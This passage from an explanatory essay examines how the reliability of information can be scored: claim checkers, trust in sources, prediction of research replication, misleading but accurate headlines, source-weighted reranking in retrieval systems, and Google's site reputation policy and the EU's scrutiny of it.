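A second checker helps if its errors are independent of the first's. In the example with 50 false claims, if a second checker with the same accuracy reviews every flag and the system keeps only the flags on which both agree, about 40 false claims and 10 true ones remain flagged on average. Four flags in five are then correct, but the system misses about 10 false claims instead of 5. GauntletScore's rule for contradictions involves a similar tradeoff. Compared with using its slower model alone, the rule reduced the share of supported claims wrongly rejected by 2.7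 percentage points on a sample of claims, but it also reduced the share of unsupported claims caught by 2.0 points.

### Trusting the evidence

A checker's verdict also depends on whether the pages it reads are right. If it finds three pages that blame the Mill Lane station for the outbreak, how much they support the claim depends on who wrote them and what those people knew. The checker could compare those pages with others, but it would have to trust the new ones too. Coady raised the same difficulty about checking Alice's word against Bill's. A critic could object that claim-level scores still rely on trust in sources and only hide it.

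The design of actual checkers supports this objection. Min and colleagues count a claim as supported if a chosen source supports it, whether or not the claim is true, and they found errors in Wikipedia. In one case, Wikipedia's text credited the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for a film, while a table there correctly listed only one. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) instructs its checker to look for confirmation in "established real-world sources", so a language model has to decide which sources are established. Outside the benchmark, GauntletScore sorts its sources into tiers. A designer who rejects publisher ratings may therefore end up using them inside the claim checker.

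Tests of checkers have a similar weakness, because somebody has to supply the right answers. Huang and colleagues had specialists with PhD-level expertise check reports in their own fields, which included some hidden test claims whose status was already known. Working alone, the specialists got only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims right. Most of those claims contained planted errors, and over half of the specialists' mistakes must have been planted errors they missed. Their accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI checkers.

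Huang and colleagues also reviewed cases where their checker disagreed with the labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. They attributed many of the disagreements to the labels and raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6 to 94.7 per cent. But reviewing only disagreements can't reveal cases where the checker and the label are both wrong, so the new figure may be too high.

One reply to the regress objection is that agreement between independent sources can support a claim without prior trust in any one of them. Truth discovery relies on this kind of agreement. It works for events that many people saw or recorded, such as a flood, an election result or a public speech. It works badly for breaking news and for anything only one person witnessed, and copied reports can make the agreement look stronger than it is. GauntletScore counts evidence with a shared origin only once.

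Readers can check other claims against primary data, such as the council's minutes for the vote count or hospital records for the number of patients admitted. They must still trust whoever kept the records, but a clerk who writes down every vote usually has less reason to distort one than a newspaper with an interest in the result.

The data needed to check a research finding are often missing. A project called SCORE looked for the data behind 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and found them for only 24 per cent, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers and got exactly the published result for 54 per cent and at least roughly the same result for 74 per cent. Even with the data, the conclusion can depend on the method of analysis. In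 another part of the project, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, each in their own way. Only 74 per cent of those analyses led to the original conclusion.

Formal proof requires the least trust in people. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, whoever wrote it. The reader still has to trust the program and check that the formal statement matches the claim in the text. Formal proof works for mathematics and some properties of software, but it can't establish empirical claims, such as what caused an outbreak.

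Direct calculation applies more widely, because ordinary articles are full of totals, percentages and comparisons. If a newspaper says that 31 patients are half of the 80 people who fell ill, anyone can see that it is wrong. But arithmetic can't show whether the 31 and the 80 are correct. For example, the *Courier*'s count of 7 to 4 adds up to the council's eleven members, but so would a false count of 6 to 5.

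None of these replies fully covers the *Courier*'s sentence on the cause of the outbreak. A laboratory could match the bacterium in the tank to the one in the patients, but someone would still have to rule out the street fair. The critic is right that checking a claim also depends on how reliable a source is. Checking can still help by replacing trust in a newspaper whose owner wants the site with trust in a laboratory that has no such interest.

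### Predicting which research claims will hold up

Researchers can also test a scientific claim by repeating the study with new data, but this is slow and expensive. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started SCORE in 2019 to find a faster way. Social Science Space's *Higher Education Reform* (2019) reported that the agency had asked for software that could give social-science claims confidence scores at least as reliable as those from the best human methods. The idea came from Adam Russell, then a programme manager at DARPA, who imagined a kind of credit score for research, according to The New York Times (2026).

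Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, found that statistical models could predict with 70 per cent accuracy whether an experiment would succeed when repeated. This was about as accurate as forecasts from markets in which scientists bet on the results.

SCORE collected claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and its researchers tried to replicate some of them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims, or 55 per cent, had a statistically significant result in the same direction when retested. The rate was 49 per cent when each of the 164 papers the claims came from counted equally. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

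The replication rate depends heavily on what counts as success. The researchers tried 13 definitions, which gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original claim false, since the second study may have missed a real effect by chance or differed from the first in some important way. So a score that predicts replication is not quite the probability that a claim is true.

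SCORE tested two methods of predicting whether claims would replicate. Group discussion was right 76 per cent of the time and betting 78 per cent, each measured in the way that favoured it most. Since about half of the papers replicated, both methods were much better than guessing.

None of SCORE's three automated systems worked consistently. One was a simulated market in which programs placed the bets. The others used features of the papers or analysed their arguments. *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems roughly matched the spread of the experts' ratings but couldn't tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The designers had built them to predict what experts would say rather than what a new study would find.

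Later systems have done better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science, which had coordinated SCORE's replications, opened a public contest in which teams gave each claim a probability of replicating. The organisers used the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. Anyone who says 50 per cent every time gets 0.25, and lower is better. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives these figures, using each team's best model:

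| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top fifth of predictions | Replication rate, bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

By the second round, the scores could help a funder decide which studies to repeat first, but they were less useful as probabilities. The third round drew its claims from research on health behaviour instead of from SCORE, and fewer of them replicated. The claims that the teams were most confident about replicated much less often than the teams had predicted.

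## What a document conveys beyond its separate claims

An article can mislead its readers and still get a perfect score from a claim checker. Suppose the *Courier* had printed this instead:

> The Mill Lane pumping station failed an inspection in May. In July, a stomach illness put 31 people in hospital. The council has now voted to close the station.

All three sentences could be true. Most readers would conclude that the station caused the outbreak, although no sentence says so. They might not if they knew that the inspectors had failed the station for a broken fence. Putting the inspection just before the illness also suggests a cause.

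Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports. In one of Yi's examples, a post gave accurate figures for changes in American poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden, but encouraged readers to credit or blame the presidents' policies and gave too little attention to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes. Yi classified 2,216 messages that fact-checkers had examined, and identified a main way of misleading in 2,052 of them. Of these, 25 per cent relied mainly on an unsupported inference, 23 per cent on exaggeration, 18 per cent on omission and only 16 per cent on fabrication or alteration. Fact-checkers had chosen the messages, so these shares don't describe public debate in general.

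A checker also needs to judge arguments as a whole. If the *Courier* blamed the station because its tank contained the same bacterium as the patients, the claims about the tank and the patients could both be true, but the argument would be weak until someone had ruled out the street fair as the source. A checker that only marks each claim true or false will miss this weakness.

A defender of claim scoring can reply that the checker should add the implied claim to its list. Human fact-checkers already do something similar. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes PolitiFact's "Half True" rating as covering statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context. Software could likewise add "the station caused the outbreak" to the *Courier*'s three claims and look for evidence. This would help in many cases, but the software would have to find the implied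 claim before splitting the text, because none of the three sentences implies it alone.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much headlines on Facebook had discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. In randomised experiments, described in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful.

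The researchers then used public ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links widely viewed in the first three months of 2021. They combined each prediction with Facebook's count of the link's views.

Seeing false claims about the vaccine lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a report from an infectious-disease research centre. But links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. That is about 0.04 views for each of Facebook's 233 million American users, which is why the estimated effect of flagged links was only 0.05 points per user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine were less persuasive per view, but far more people saw them, so their estimated effect was 2.28 points per user, 46 times as large.

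These estimates depend on several assumptions. The experiments covered only 1 per cent of the headlines, so the effects of the others are predictions. People answering a survey may pay more attention to a headline than people scrolling past it. Adding up the effects assumes that a user's tenth worrying headline matters as much as the first. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, which combines exposure with belief in a similar way, warns that such models simplify how people come across content. The researchers also estimated that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated without the unflagged stories. That figure also depends on how intentions translate into behaviour, and Allen calls it "back-of-the-envelope" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024).

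The comparison between flagged and unflagged stories is more reliable than the totals, because it depends mostly on the difference in how often each group was viewed. Even if the method had exaggerated the effect of unflagged stories tenfold and estimated the effect of flagged ones correctly, the unflagged stories would still have had more than four times the effect of the flagged ones.

However, a story can lower vaccination intentions without being misleading, as an accurate report of a real side effect might. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French paper on false news, objects that many criticisms of vaccines are legitimate and that hiding them could deepen distrust. The study of sceptical stories therefore measured their influence, not the share of them that misled.

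The most-viewed story seems to have misled people. Its headline in the *Chicago Tribune* began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", and it got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The *Tribune* would probably have scored well as a publisher, and the headline would have passed a claim check, because the doctor did die. Even the whole article might have scored well, since it acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. But according to Walsh, in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, more than 90 per cent of people browsing social media read only the headline. A scorer should therefore judge the headline separately and compare it with the article.

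### Accurate articles shared to mislead

The *Tribune*'s headline was misleading as written, but in other cases readers supply the misleading part. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) looked for mainstream articles that the same Twitter users tended to share along with fake news, using a panel of 1.6 million American users between May 2018 and November 2021. They counted a site as fake news if NewsGuard had found that it regularly published false content. They scored each pair of a fake and a reliable article by how many users had shared both, adjusting for each article's popularity. Mainstream articles in the top 1 per cent of scores became the "co-shared" group. The control group came from the same outlets but excluded the top 5 per cent.

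A program then reduced sentences to simple narratives such as "vaccine cause shingles". Co-shared articles averaged 0.94 narratives that also appeared in false claims or recurred in fake news, compared with 0.58 for the control group. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for the politics of each article's audience.

This is weaker evidence of misuse than it may seem, because the narratives are designed to be neither true nor false. One of the most common in the co-shared articles was "russian hack dnc", about the hacking of the Democratic National Committee. It matched both a sentence reporting that the Mueller inquiry had found that Russians hacked the committee and a sentence disputing it. A match shows that two texts describe the same kind of event, but they may disagree about whether it happened.

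In November 2022 *The Washington Post* ran the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". It was true but misleading, because most Americans were vaccinated by then. Suppose 800,000 people in a city are vaccinated and 80 of them die, while 60 of the 200,000 unvaccinated people die. Vaccinated people make up 57 per cent of the deaths, although their risk is only a third as high. People who shared anti-vaccine articles from unreliable sites were especially likely to share the *Post* article. The *Post* later changed the headline.

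Goel and colleagues also examined nine co-shared articles from liberal outlets that mentioned vaccinated people spreading disease. Three had misleading or oversimplified headlines. For example, a headline in *The Hill* about vaccinated people spreading the delta variant could suggest that they were mainly responsible for its spread, which the article didn't claim. Other articles were old reports of vaccine failures that users had reposted to make a point about current vaccines.

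A document is at fault if an ordinary reader would get a false impression from it as published. *The Hill*'s headline fails that test. An old report that was clear and accurate about a past failure passes it. If someone reposts that report as evidence about a different vaccine, the fault is theirs. The repost is a new document with its own implied claim, so a scorer should judge it separately. Lowering the original report's score would penalise accurate reporting because someone dishonest shared it.

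Goel and colleagues advise journalists to consider how people are likely to use a story. The advice is reasonable for wording a headline, but it is a poor basis for scoring the finished article.

### Turning claim scores into a document score

A system that has scored every claim still needs a rule for combining the scores. The simplest is the mean. If an article's central claim is false but its 19 minor claims are true, the mean is 95 per cent. Another rule gives the document the score of its worst claim, which is zero here. A third is a weighted average, in which more important claims count for more.

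Suppose the central claim counts as much as the 19 minor ones together. The rules then give these scores:

| Article | Mean | Minimum | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central claim false, 19 minor claims true | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| One minor claim false, the rest true | 95% | 0% | 97% |
| Central fact left out, 19 minor claims true | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither the mean nor the minimum can distinguish a false central claim from a wrong middle initial. With the minimum, a single mistake by a checker can also give a completely accurate article a score of zero. Weighting the claims separates the first two articles, but no rule for combining the claims in a text can detect an omitted fact. For that, the scorer needs a list of what the text should have included. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes measuring the share of relevant facts that a text covers, with more weight on the important ones.

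Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested such rules on AI-written answers to 6,733 questions. They had a language model remove or falsify the most important fact in each answer and change as little else as possible. In one answer, for example, Geronimo became a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. A language model also labelled the claims that were vital to answering the question. For questions with a single right answer, the results were:

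| Version of the answer | Claims supported | Vital claims supported | Answers with any vital claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6% | 72.8% | 45.0% |
| Key fact removed | 82.8% | 72.2% | 42.2% |
| Key fact falsified | 76.6% | 48.7% | 89.5% |

Falsifying the key fact lowered the ordinary average by only six points. Rejecting any answer with an unsupported vital claim caught nearly 90 per cent of the falsified answers, but it also rejected 45 per cent of the originals. Some of the rejected originals probably contained real errors. For open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography, the same rule caught 74 per cent of the falsified answers and rejected 53 per cent of the originals.

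None of these measures detected the missing facts. Wanner and colleagues did better by listing vital facts from reference documents and checking how many each answer covered. For single-answer questions, removing the key fact cut average coverage from 52 to 27 per cent. But the original answers covered only about half the listed facts, so low coverage is weak evidence that a particular answer omits something essential.

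It is also unclear where the weights should come from. Wanner and colleagues ranked claims by their importance to the user's question, but left open how to turn a ranking into weights. A newspaper article answers different questions for different readers. A councillor may care most about the *Courier*'s vote count, and a patient about the cause of the illness. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives more weight to facts that appear in more of its AI-written reference answers. That would work badly for news, because a fact that only one careful reporter discovered would get little weight. A system could avoid some of this difficulty by showing the central claim's score next to the average.

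### Programs that learn a publisher's style

Other systems score the document directly. In *Detecting Misinformation with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals and Weak Supervision* (2023), Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues had language models of the time answer 18 questions about each article, such as whether it cited experts or made sensational claims. A statistical model then combined the answers into a verdict. On two datasets, this method beat classifiers trained on labelled articles. In one dataset, the false articles were pro-Kremlin pieces that a European Union project had flagged, and the true ones were articles that the project had cited to refute them. A program could do well on such a test by recognising which kind of publisher each article came from.

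The risk is greater when a classifier learns from publisher labels, which often don't match the accuracy of individual articles. Suppose every article labeled reliable in the training data comes from a news agency that begins its reports with a city and date, and every article labeled unreliable comes from a blog that ends with a request for donations. The classifier can get every label right by learning these habits, but it will then misjudge a careful blog that asks for donations.

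Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, built a benchmark called misinfo-general to measure this problem. It contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers between 2017 and 2022, with labels based on Media Bias/Fact Check. They removed duplicates and masked publishers' references to themselves, then trained a small language model to separate reliable from unreliable articles. They tested it on articles like those in its training data and on articles that differed in one respect. The scores are correlations between the program's verdicts and the labels:

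| What was new in the test articles | Familiar articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| An event (the COVID-19 pandemic) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The pandemic introduced many new words but didn't lower the score, probably because established publishers wrote about it in their usual ways. The large drop for right-leaning publishers suggests that the program had partly learned what unreliable writing looks like on one side of politics.

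The clearest evidence that programs learn style came from reducing the number of publishers in the training data. When it included only the largest publisher in each category, the performance gap between familiar and new publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5, even though the program still had hundreds of thousands of articles to learn from. Many older datasets have few publishers, so high scores on them may be a poor guide to how a classifier would handle an unfamiliar site.

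Recognising individual publishers can't explain everything the program learned, because the same model scored only 0.18 when Verhoeven and colleagues trained it to name an article's publisher. The program could still have learned a style that many unreliable publishers share. The labels are also a poor test of accuracy. The researchers read 157 articles from across the categories and judged only 30 not credible, 26 of which came from publishers with a bad label.

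### Recent language models as judges of documents

Larger models did better than the specially trained program on a sample of 28,000 articles from the benchmark. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.52 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the program. The reasoning models often used information from outside an article about the publishers and people it quoted. That information is useful, but it means their scores may not show how well they would judge an unknown site. The models also received only the first few hundred words of each article, and the test compared their ratings with publisher labels, so it doesn't show whether those ratings would match the judgment of an expert who had read the whole article.

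Yi's tests of newer models are closer to the task of judging what a text conveys. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, read each message with a short description of its context, but did not see the fact-checkers' evidence. They then stated what readers would probably conclude. Depending on the model, between 84 and 97 per cent of answers fully matched the reference interpretation, and Claude Fable 5 did best.

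The models were much worse at identifying how a message misled. Yi measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases of a category or wrongly assigns others to it. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average across the categories, 0.52. On messages that weren't misleading, it scored 0.39 and the other four models scored below 0.2. Only 63 of the 2,216 messages were in that category, so if a model wrongly assigned even a modest share of the others to it, those errors would outnumber the correct answers.

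These figures measure agreement with experts only indirectly. A language model drafted the reference answers before people checked them. GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted the evidence, so its own results may be too high. The reference interpretations are judgements about what readers would conclude, whereas Allen, Watts and Rand measured how headlines affected people.

Even so, the results suggest that a language model could read the whole document and write down the conclusion readers are likely to draw, and a claim checker could then look for evidence about it. That conclusion would be that the vaccine probably killed the doctor for the *Tribune*'s headline, and that the station caused the outbreak for the *Courier*'s three sentences. The checker would still need the inspection report to find out that the station had failed because of a broken fence.

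## How the unit of scoring changes search results

To find the inspection report, a claim checker needs a search program that ranks it above thousands of other pages about pumping stations. The program's designer can use reliability scores at several stages. She can filter the index (the collection of pages the program searches) before anyone asks a question, rerank the pages that match a query, or have the program get an answer from each source separately and then weight the answers.

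Filtering takes little computation but is hard to undo. Once the gossip site is out of the index, no query can retrieve its accurate report of the council's vote. Reranking keeps a poorly rated page available in case nothing better matches. A person can scroll down to the sixth result, but a chatbot whose language model receives only five pages can't use it, so a small drop in rank can have the same effect as removing the page. Weighting answers preserves disagreement the longest, because the program still has all the answers, three blaming the station and one blaming the street fair, when it chooses between them. It also takes the most computation, because a model has to process every source.

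### Multiplying similarity by a source weight

The simplest way to rerank is to multiply each page's similarity to the query by a weight for its source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write this as

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s_d)$$

where $q$ is the query, $d$ is the document and $\lambda(s_d)$ is the weight for its type of source. For health questions, they gave peer-reviewed papers a weight of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, organisations' reports 0.70, blogs 0.50, posts by ordinary users 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated pages 0.30.

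Suppose a blog page has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and a journal page has 0.50. The blog page scores 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, and the journal page scores 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475. The journal page ranks first despite its lower similarity.

The ranking depends on the size of the weights as well as their order. If the designer takes the square root of every weight, the source types stay in the same order, with journals still above blogs. But the blog page now scores 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57 and beats the journal page, which scores 0.50 × 0.97 = 0.49. The blog page is 1.6 times as similar to the query as the journal page, which isn't enough to win when the journal's weight is 1.9 times the blog's, but is enough when square roots reduce that ratio to 1.4. With the original weights, the formula from *RAVE*, which adds 0.6 times relevance to 0.4 times credibility, gives both pages a score of 0.68.

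Multiplying makes sense if the similarity is the probability that a page answers the query and the weight is the probability that its answer is true. If these are independent, their product is the probability that the page gives a true answer. But a similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that four in five such pages are relevant, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose their weights by judgement. A designer would have to test different weights on queries whose best results she already knew.

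### The same two pages with other scores

These weights apply to types of source, so they are even coarser than publisher ratings. Every blog gets 0.50, regardless of its author's expertise.

Suppose the query asks how soon someone with a stomach illness can go back to work. The blog's author is an infection nurse who cites official guidance, and the journal paper reports a small trial that lost track of half its patients. A program that scored documents might give the blog page 0.85 and the paper 0.60. Both pages say that people should wait two days after their symptoms stop, and a claim checker considers that 90 per cent likely to be true. The blog page also says that garlic cures the illness, which the checker puts at 5 per cent. The paper says garlic has no effect, which the checker puts at 85 per cent. If the similarities are the same for a question about garlic, the pages score as follows:

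| Similarity multiplied by | Blog page | Journal page |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Weight for type of source | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| Square root of that weight | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Document score | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Claim score, question about work | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Claim score, question about garlic | 0.04 | 0.425 |

The blog page is a good result for one question and a terrible one for the other.

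The scores also become available at different times. A publisher's rating exists before a page is published. A program can score a document when it indexes it, and again whenever the document changes. It can also extract and score claims in advance, as Knowledge-Based Trust did with simple facts, but which claim matters depends on the query. If nobody has scored that claim, the program must check it while the user waits.

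Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's program picks its five results from the 15 most similar pages. If each page makes 20 claims, checking them all would take 300 checks per query. Checking only the claim on each page that answers the query would take 15. At the DeepFact checker's price of $1.16 per claim, that would still cost about $17. It is much cheaper to choose pages by publisher and document scores, then check only the few claims that end up in the answer, but the checker then never checks pages that the cheaper scores have excluded.

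### A small test of source weights

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their formula on 120 health documents. Ten were false pages that closely matched the test queries and were honestly labeled as AI-generated or user posts. The researchers ran ten queries on subjects such as vaccine safety and drug interactions and examined the top five results for each, 50 in all.

The source weights raised precision at 5, the share of the top five results that were relevant, from 0.48 to 0.72, or from 24 results to 36. The share that were planted false pages fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 results to 14. The number of false pages fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. All ten queries still returned at least one false page.

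The researchers counted a page as relevant if it was on the right topic, so the gain in precision doesn't show that the results were more often true. Source weights can improve precision measured this way only if pages from highly weighted sources are also more often on topic. They were in this collection, but may not be in others.

The researchers suggest that the two queries got worse because reweighting pushed accurate pages from other poorly rated sources out of the results. For example, after reweighting, a planted user post with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.24, while an accurate page of unknown origin with a similarity of 0.65 scores 0.23. The accurate page would rank higher on similarity alone.

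They also varied the gap between the highest and lowest weights for four of the queries. Precision on these was 0.50 without weights, 0.55 with a gap of 0.25, and 0.80 with the original gap of 0.65. Widening the gap to 0.89 brought no further gain. Taking square roots of the weights would narrow the original gap to 0.43, a value they didn't test.

Ten queries are too few to show that the method works in general, and the researchers call their results exploratory. The honest labels also made the test easier. If an attacker can pass off a false page with a similarity of 0.80 as a peer-reviewed paper, the page scores 0.76 and ranks above both pages in the earlier example. The researchers conclude that a program needs evidence from the content as well as from the source.

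### Learning the weights from answers

RA-RAG, the system that Hwang and colleagues built to estimate sources' reliability from their agreement, doesn't need anyone to choose the weights. Before its weighted vote, it rescales each estimated reliability $\hat w$ to

$$v=N\hat w-1$$

where $N$ is the number of sources, and so the largest possible number of different answers. A source that did no better than picking one of $N$ answers at random would get a weight of zero.

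Rescaling reliabilities can change which answer wins. Suppose two of six sources, each right half the time, agree on one answer, while a third, right 90 per cent of the time, gives another. With the raw reliabilities, the pair wins by 1.0 to 0.9. After rescaling, the single source wins by 4.4 to 4. The model behind Knowledge-Based Trust also favours the single source. With five possible false answers, the single source has a likelihood ratio of 45, while the pair has a combined ratio of 5 × 5, or 25.

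Consulting every source is expensive, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable and stops once four have given a relevant answer. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, this cut the cost of a query from 9.6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent, while accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 per cent. The most reliable sources often contain nothing relevant to a particular question, and accuracy was 68.9 per cent when the program used the four most reliable regardless.

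Hwang and colleagues also simulated nine sources, some right 90 per cent of the time and the others only 10 per cent. A simple majority vote did much worse once more than four of the nine were unreliable, while RA-RAG still performed well. It could not have done so if the unreliable sources had all copied the same falsehoods.

In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) start with individual sentences. In one version of their system, a program gives a language model different selections of sentences from a page and measures how much closer each sentence brings the model's answer to the one it gives from the whole page. When the question was who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the sentence naming Wilhelm Röntgen scored 0.36, and the next two sentences, about other winners, scored zero.

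The program averages the sentence scores to get a score for the page. If the model's answer draws on the page and is correct, the program adds the page's score to its source's reliability total. If the answer is wrong, it subtracts the score. To rank pages for later questions, it combines the source's total with the page's relevance:

$$\text{score}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{relevance}+\alpha\times\text{reliability}$$

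Here the program first rescales the reliability totals to between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much they count. A second total, for usefulness, records how often the model's answers draw on a source. Sources with higher totals get more queries. The system keeps both totals on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that no single operator can alter them.

The sentence scores measure how much each sentence influences the answer, not whether it is true. A false sentence that determines the answer gets a high score, and the program penalises its source only if someone reports that the answer was wrong.

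Lu and colleagues tested the system with six sources, ranging from entirely clean to entirely corrupted. In one test, all six held the same documents, with different shares of the correct answers replaced by random words. In the other, each source held different documents, some clean and some corrupted. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly by two sizes of the Llama language model:

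| Model and test | Corrupted data, no scores | Corrupted data, with scores | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, same documents | 30.6 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| Smaller, different documents | 28.7 | 30.6 | 44.2 |
| Larger, same documents | 37.4 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| Larger, different documents | 34.4 | 37.4 | 49.0 |

The scores helped a lot when every source covered the same material, but only a little when they didn't. In the second test, the cleanest source held only a third of the documents needed to answer the questions, so raising its rank often brought up an irrelevant page instead of the right page from a less reliable source. The researchers had reduced $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.2 in that test to limit this problem. Even in the first test, ranking by reliability alone lowered the smaller model's accuracy to about 34 per cent.

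### Third-party pages on trusted sites

When a search engine rates a whole website as a single unit, people have a reason to publish on sites they don't run. Google calls this site reputation abuse, and the search industry calls it parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* describes a payday lender that pays a respected website to carry its pages. The pages rank well because of the host, and readers think they are dealing with the host. *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, describes a reputable medical site with a page promoting online casinos.

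The reranking formula shows how much such pages can gain. Suppose a newspaper has a weight of 0.90, while the coupon section that another company runs on its site would earn only 0.40 on its own record. A coupon page with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.63 with the newspaper's weight and 0.28 with its own. The advantage works the same way in Google's ranking, although Google uses many more signals and, as the comparison with PageRank showed, a website's standing in search doesn't measure its accuracy.

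Google introduced a policy against site reputation abuse in March 2024 and widened it that November, according to Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026). A human reviewer can impose a "manual action", which demotes only the offending section of the site. Moving the pages to another folder or subdomain of the same site doesn't lift the penalty, and Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns that it may lead to broader action against the site.

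Publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews with paid links are ordinary sources of income. In April 2025 several European media associations asked the European Commission to intervene, complaining of opaque penalties and inconsistent enforcement (MLex's *Google’s 'site reputation abuse' policy infringes EU's DMA, publishers say* (2025)). On 13 November the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on the largest technology platforms. According to CDE Almería's *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content*, the Commission is examining whether Google gives publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search results. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that the policy affects a "common and legitimate way for publishers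 to monetise their websites and content".

Google called the investigation misguided and pointed out that a German court had dismissed a similar claim. It argued that without the policy, sites could buy a better ranking instead of earning one.

Neither argument establishes whether the pages are good, since an outside partner may test products more carefully than a newspaper's own staff. But Google has a strong case for not giving the partner's pages the newspaper's standing, because the newspaper earned that standing with work the partner didn't do.

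In May 2026 Google offered to change its spam policy, and interested parties had until the following week to comment, according to The Star's *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced the result on 28 August. Since 30 August, manual actions have had no effect on results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Instead, Google may separate the section from the rest of the site in its systems so that "over time, it ranks independently". The demotions continue elsewhere. Sites that dispute a manual action can ask Google to reconsider, and some can then go to mediation.

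The same page can therefore rank well for searchers in Berlin and disappear for those in Boston (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*). According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe*, this is the first time the effect of a Google spam policy has depended on where the searcher is.

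Rijo explains that a demotion pushes a page below where it would otherwise rank, while separation only removes the advantage it got from its host. In the coupon example, separation would reduce the page's score from 0.63 to 0.28, and a demotion could reduce it further. If the section later improved and its weight rose to 0.80, the page's score would rise to 0.56 under separation, but a demotion would keep the page down until Google lifted the manual action.

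For a system meant to measure reliability, scoring a section separately from its host is the better remedy because the score then reflects the section's own record. However, this requires enough evidence about the section, and Google hasn't said how long the process takes. Until it is complete, a bad section may still benefit from its host.

The Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor how Google applied the new policy, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). A company that breaches the Digital Markets Act can be fined up to 10 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover. The Commission had aimed to finish its investigation within 12 months, according to SBC News' *Google hit with EU probe over suspected demoting of news sites* (2025). By early December 2026, that target had passed and there was no report of a fine or a formal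 end to the case.

### Established sites and new ones

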